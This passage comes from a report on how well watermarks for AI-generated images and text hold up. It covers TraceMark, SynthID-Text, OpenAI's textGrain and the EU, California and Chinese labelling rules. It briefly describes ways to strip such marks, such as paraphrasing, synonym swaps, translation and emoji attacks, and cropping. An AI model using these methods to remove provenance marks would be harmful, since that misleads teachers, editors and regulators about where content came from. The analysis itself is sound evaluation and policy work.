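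Abud and colleagues write that robustness is increasingly becoming the main limit, because recent schemes such as PixelSeal, ChunkySeal and InvisMark hide longer messages in undamaged pictures than older schemes do, with no loss of quality. The tests on damaged pictures support this view, but the benchmark compares finished schemes from different research groups. It doesn't vary the message length within one design, so it can't show how much robustness a scheme loses with each extra bit.

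The schemes that survive regeneration best can be vulnerable to geometric changes such as cropping and rotation. Gaussian Shading did well against regeneration in the benchmark, but it failed after a half crop in Gesny and Giboulot's tests. MaXsive, another initial-noise scheme that did well against regeneration, adds an X-shaped template to the noise so that its detector can correct for rotation and similar changes.

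### What regeneration does to a hidden message

Regeneration differs from compression because the new picture contains only what the generative model keeps or adds. Petrov and colleagues' large capacities depend on tiny differences between pixel values, which a generative model need not reproduce. The neural compressor in their own calculation encodes a picture in only 10,240 bits, so its output can carry at most that much information. A faint watermark has to share those bits with the picture's content.

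In text-guided editing, the model also changes the picture to follow an instruction such as "make the hair blond". *TRACEMARK* tested existing schemes by giving each of 100 users a different message, editing the marked pictures and choosing the user whose message was closest to the one recovered. Before editing, and after JPEG compression or blur, the three 100-bit schemes had margins of at least 42 bits and identified the right user at least 97% of the time.

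After edits with InstructPix2Pix, an editor based on Stable Diffusion, the margin was 36 bits for RoSteALS and close to zero for TrustMark and VINE-R. RoSteALS identified the right user 97.5% of the time, and the other two did so about half the time. With another editor, sd-turbo, all three margins were negative, and accuracy fell to 43.6% for RoSteALS, 9.3% for VINE-R and 1.3% for TrustMark. Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the RoSteALS result shows that a scheme with a negative margin can still do much better than chance, although it can't identify users reliably.

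The size of the edit doesn't explain these differences. InstructPix2Pix and SDXL-Turbo changed pictures by nearly the same amount, measured in the compressed representation of a third model. But RoSteALS scored 97.5% on InstructPix2Pix and 24.9% on SDXL-Turbo, while VINE-R scored 52.9% and 92.2%. RoSteALS builds on a model from the same family as InstructPix2Pix, and VINE-R builds on SDXL-Turbo. A watermark may survive better when the editor resembles the model the watermark is built on, but this comparison can't establish the cause.

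### Training a mark through an editor

*TRACEMARK* trains its watermark using the image editor InstructPix2Pix. One network adds a faint pattern for the requesting user, and the editor then changes the picture. A second network turns the edited picture into a list of 128 numbers and picks the user whose learned reference list is most similar. Training backpropagates errors in identifying the user through the editor, whose weights stay fixed, to adjust the pattern.

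In a controlled comparison with three instructions, this training raised accuracy after InstructPix2Pix edits from 42.0% to 92.0%, while accuracy before editing stayed at about 98%. The gain also appeared when the second network read a 100-bit message instead of comparing lists, so it comes mainly from including the editor in training.

The next table shows how often each scheme identified the right user among 100, for four instructions with 100 pictures each. TraceMark's training used only InstructPix2Pix.

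| Scheme | Picture width | Before editing | InstructPix2Pix | sd-turbo | ChordEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceMark | 256 pixels | 98.5% | 90.7% | 87.3% | 28.7% |
| TrustMark | 256 pixels | 100% | 55.7% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| RoSteALS | 256 pixels | 100% | 99.5% | 42.0% | 8.3% |
| VINE-R | 256 pixels | 100% | 60.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| VINE-R | 512 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robust-Wide | 256 pixels | 100% | 97.5% | 29.7% | 5.0% |
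| Robust-Wide | 512 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.3% |

At 256 pixels, TraceMark did much better than the others on editors it wasn't trained on. But VINE-R and Robust-Wide produce marks at 512 pixels, and shrinking their pictures to 256 removed most of their robustness. At 512 pixels, their marks survived all three editors almost perfectly, partly because the editors changed the larger pictures only 64% to 85% as much as the smaller ones. Nobody has tested TraceMark at 512 pixels, so the table can't show which approach is better at equal size.

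TraceMark also alters the image more. Its average PSNR was 30.4 dB, compared with 42.1 dB for TrustMark and 36.5 dB for VINE-R. Weakening TraceMark's watermark until the PSNR reached 36.6 dB reduced its accuracy after InstructPix2Pix edits from 86.0% to 50.5%.

The tests used pictures from the training collection, so accuracy on new pictures could be lower. Each model is built for one type of picture and one instruction. When eight of these models were tested on other instructions, they named the right user 63.5% of the time on average, ranging from 12.0% to 97.5% depending on the pair of instructions. The system always names a registered user, even for a picture without a mark, so a working service would need a rule for returning no name. The evaluation covers edits that users request, but not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

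With 500 users and separately trained models, average accuracy was 87.5%. Identifying one of 500 users takes only 9 bits. A billion users would require more bits, leaving far less room for errors after each edit. The current version of TraceMark would also need retraining every time new users joined.

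## How robust are the watermarks used in products, and what do the laws require?

The watermarks in products survive light changes but often fail after heavier editing, and no law yet sets a numerical test for how much they must survive. In late 2026 the main AI companies mark their output with hidden watermarks in the words or pixels themselves and with signed metadata, a note attached to the file that records which tool made it. The usual metadata format is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the note, but the note is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes.

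Google marks Gemini's text and its generated images with SynthID, a family of hidden marks developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI has put SynthID into its images since May 2026 and into audio since July, together with C2PA metadata. It has its own scheme for text, textGrain. Anthropic chose a version of Google's text scheme for new Claude models, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. Image files from Claude get only C2PA metadata, so a screenshot of a chart made by Claude carries no mark. Meta also attaches C2PA metadata (InfoQ, 2026).

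### One step of SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the text scheme, which picks each token through a knockout tournament.

Suppose the text so far is "By then the soup was", and the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.5, "salty" 0.3 and "thin" 0.2. The program draws four candidates from these probabilities, such as "hot", "salty", "hot" and "thin". A hash of the key and the preceding four tokens gives every word a 0 or a 1 for each round. In the first round, "salty" has a 1 and the other two words have a 0. "Salty" beats "hot" in the first pair, while "hot" and "thin" tie in the second, and a coin flip picks "hot". The second round uses new bits. If "hot" now has a 1 and "salty" a 0, the program writes "hot".

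The hash assigns the bits independently of the model's probabilities, so each of the four candidates is equally likely to win on average over keys. The winning word therefore follows the model's distribution.

The detector recomputes the bits of the words in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages one half. In a first-round pair, the winner's bit is 1 three quarters of the time if the candidates are different words, and half of the time if they are the same word. Two draws from the soup example give the same word 38% of the time, so the winner's expected bit is $0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.62 = 0.655$. If the model gave one word a probability of 98%, two draws would differ only about 4% of the time, and the excess over one half would fall from 0.155 to 0.01. Later rounds contribute less because their candidates are more often the same word. The published configuration has 30 rounds, which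 would require about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the winner's probabilities directly.

With a context of four tokens, randomly replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of positions intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24% intact. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits weaken this kind of watermark, particularly paraphrasing by another model, and that the watermark is hard to detect in short or predictable text. Their live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses measured quality rather than robustness, and users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

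Ai and He independently tested the published method on an open model, and detection after paraphrase ranged from 2% to 65%. These tests did not use Gemini's own settings, which could give higher or lower detection rates.

Anthropic expects that light editing will leave some of Claude's watermark in place and that replacing every word will remove it. The company says it is arguable whether text rewritten that completely is still AI-generated. But replacing every word takes very little effort. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson writes that a little extra work, such as the translation and emoji attacks described earlier, removes watermarks of this kind, including the one he proposed.

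### What OpenAI's figures imply

textGrain lets the provider decide how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. It sorts the vocabulary into groups, and the key fills a table with random scores, one row per group and several columns. At each step the program picks a column at random and shifts probability towards the groups that score well in it. Averaged over the columns, every word keeps the model's probability.

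The shift must stay within a budget equal to a share $\beta$ of the token's entropy. At $\beta = 0$ there is no mark. At $\beta = 0.5$ the key determines at most half of the entropy, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. A token with $h$ nats of entropy then carries at most $0.5h$ nats of evidence, so the shortest text in which anyone could detect the mark is twice as long as at $\beta = 1$.

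*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) calculates how much text is needed to detect this design after editing. On edited Gumbel-max text, a detector that sums scores needs far more tokens than the best possible detector, 400 against 40 in the earlier example. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, no detector can work with less than the longer length, and if the budget also shrinks, that length grows in proportion to $1/\beta$.

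Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss of detectability to textGrain's small number of columns rather than its entropy budget, because a toy scheme they built uses up exactly as much entropy and stays detectable where textGrain does not. Adding columns as texts get longer recovers part of the loss, but only with a better detector than the sum of scores in the textGrain report. They propose one that needs neither the model's probabilities nor the edit rate. These results are theoretical and apply to long texts, so they don't predict a detection rate for a particular essay.

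OpenAI has published such rates. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais reports that the detector, set to a false-positive rate of 1%, caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages in answers to questions from a Reddit forum. In a separate test on 400 tokens, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% lowered it to 17%.

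If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to average scores of 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations above chance. So 73% of the evidence survived the milder edit and 37% survived the heavier one. This is roughly the loss expected if each replaced word spoils the evidence at its own position and the next two or three. Xiang Li, a co-author of the textGrain report, gives the same explanation in Desmarais's article.

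The score grows at best with the square root of the length, so restoring 92% detection after the heavier edit would take at least seven times as much text, or about 3,000 tokens. Synonym replacement is a mild edit, because it keeps every sentence in place.

### What the companies don't publish

Nobody outside these companies knows how often their detectors flag unmarked text in use. OpenAI's 1% figure is a target, and Anthropic describes how Claude's mark works without giving a detection rate or a false-positive rate. None of the three companies has published results on text that users edited for their own purposes. Neither Google nor OpenAI has said how many bits SynthID hides in an image.

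There is even less evidence for images. Google DeepMind's October 2025 paper on SynthID-Image reports that Google had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames. However, its benchmark covers SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners, which matched or beat published post-hoc schemes after common changes to the image. This gives little direct evidence about the version in Google's products.

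Outsiders could fill these gaps if they could run the detectors. OpenAI offers a public checker for images and audio, but treats a missing signal as inconclusive because someone may have removed it. Access to text detectors is much more limited. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic gives access to eligible groups, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some business customers.

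A positive result for Claude's watermark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude translates a person's own essay, the translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. Proofreading leaves only a handful of marked words, usually too few to detect.

### What the laws ask a mark to withstand

The EU, California and China all require marks on AI-generated content, but they ask for different things.

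| Rule | In force | Content covered | What the mark must convey | What it must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Text, images, audio, video | That the content is "artificially generated or manipulated" | It must be "robust", as far as "technically feasible" |
| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio, video | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where feasible |
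| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video | Provider's name or code and a content number, in the file's metadata | No technical test, but a ban on deleting or altering labels |

Two of these dates moved. California's legislature postponed SB 942 from January to 2 August 2026, and CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, confirms that it took effect then. In the EU, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) still described the December date for older systems as a proposal in June. Engadget reported in October that the date was settled, and Anthropic is adding marks to its older models under the same transition.

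The Act also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, which fits the proofreading case but not the translation.

The EU's Code of Practice adds some detail on how to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the summer. The first draft required several layers of marking for everything, but the final version accepts a single layer for free-form text that cannot carry metadata, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. Signatories may use a different technique if they prove to the authorities that it is equally robust.

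Desmarais reports that no clear legal benchmark exists for how well a watermark should work, so it is uncertain whether textGrain complies. IPTC, a standards body for news media, says that no existing technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable at once, and that the Code therefore sets out how signatories can work towards those four goals.

### Do the laws assume a readable message?

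Li and colleagues argue that watermark laws tacitly require extraction, because a phrase such as "in a machine-readable format" presumes an object that someone can extract. Complying with these laws would therefore take as much text as extraction needs.

The EU AI Act requires AI-generated text to be detectable as such. That is a yes-or-no question, and answering it takes far less text than reading a message or naming a user. Neither Claude's mark nor OpenAI's identifies the user. The Act's recitals list metadata, logging and fingerprints alongside watermarks as acceptable techniques, so a machine-readable mark can be a label in a file header, which can hold any message. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, so a provider doesn't break the law by failing to do what is mathematically impossible.

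SB 942 fits the argument better because it requires a message. The message may be a link, so a 64-bit identifier that leads to a web page would be enough. In text, 64 bits would take at least 32 tokens at 1.4 nats per token. But SB 942 doesn't cover text, and images can hold far more than 64 bits. The Sana generator's starting noise, for example, could keep about 2,600 bits after strong JPEG compression. Providers in California instead have to worry about whether the identifier can still be read after a rotation, a tight crop or an AI edit. China's measures avoid the difficulty of extracting a message from a watermark by putting the message in metadata, but it is lost whenever someone re-saves the file without the metadata.

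The EU may still need watermarks that carry a short message because of its interoperability rule. By 2 February 2027, signatories must either route detection queries through a common standard or add what the Code calls a "publicly readable signpost" showing which detector to use. If 20 providers each ran a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and a checker tried them all, 18% of unmarked texts would trigger at least one. To bring the overall rate back to 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of 0.05%. On OpenAI's figures, and again assuming bell curves, detection at that threshold would drop from 80% to about 45% at 200 tokens, and from 95% to about 75% at 400.

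A signpost that names one of 20 providers must carry 4.3 bits, or 3.0 nats, which is about the same as the $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats of extra evidence that the stricter threshold requires. But in plain text, anyone who can read the signpost can also delete it.

### What a regulator could measure

A regulator could fix a false-positive rate, a list of edits and several kinds of text, then ask each provider for the shortest passage in which its detector still catches 95% of marked texts. Those lengths would be far more useful to a teacher or an editor than a claim that a watermark is "robust". On OpenAI's published figures, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, textGrain would need at least 1,200 tokens (about 900 words) if synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and nearly 5,000 if they replaced 25%.

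The kinds of text matter because a provider could otherwise test only on stories, where the model has many words to choose from, and leave out summaries and code. Reporting the average surprisal of the test passages would correct for this, and the provider can calculate it because it has the model. For images, the regulator should publish a separate result for each kind of change, since an average can hide a complete failure on one kind.

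Measuring a detector's false-positive rate takes a large sample of human writing. If a detector flags none of 1,000 human texts, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 texts with no flags. The sample should include translations and formulaic writing, because repeated phrases are one reason measured rates exceed calculated ones.

Robustness would be the wrong target on its own, though. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) warns that robust marks invite the kind of forgery that SEAL and EditGuard try to detect in images, while unforgeable marks, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. It suggests combining the two, but plain text cannot carry metadata. A test for text watermarks would therefore have to include edits that reverse a passage's meaning, and penalize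 schemes whose detectors still accept the result.
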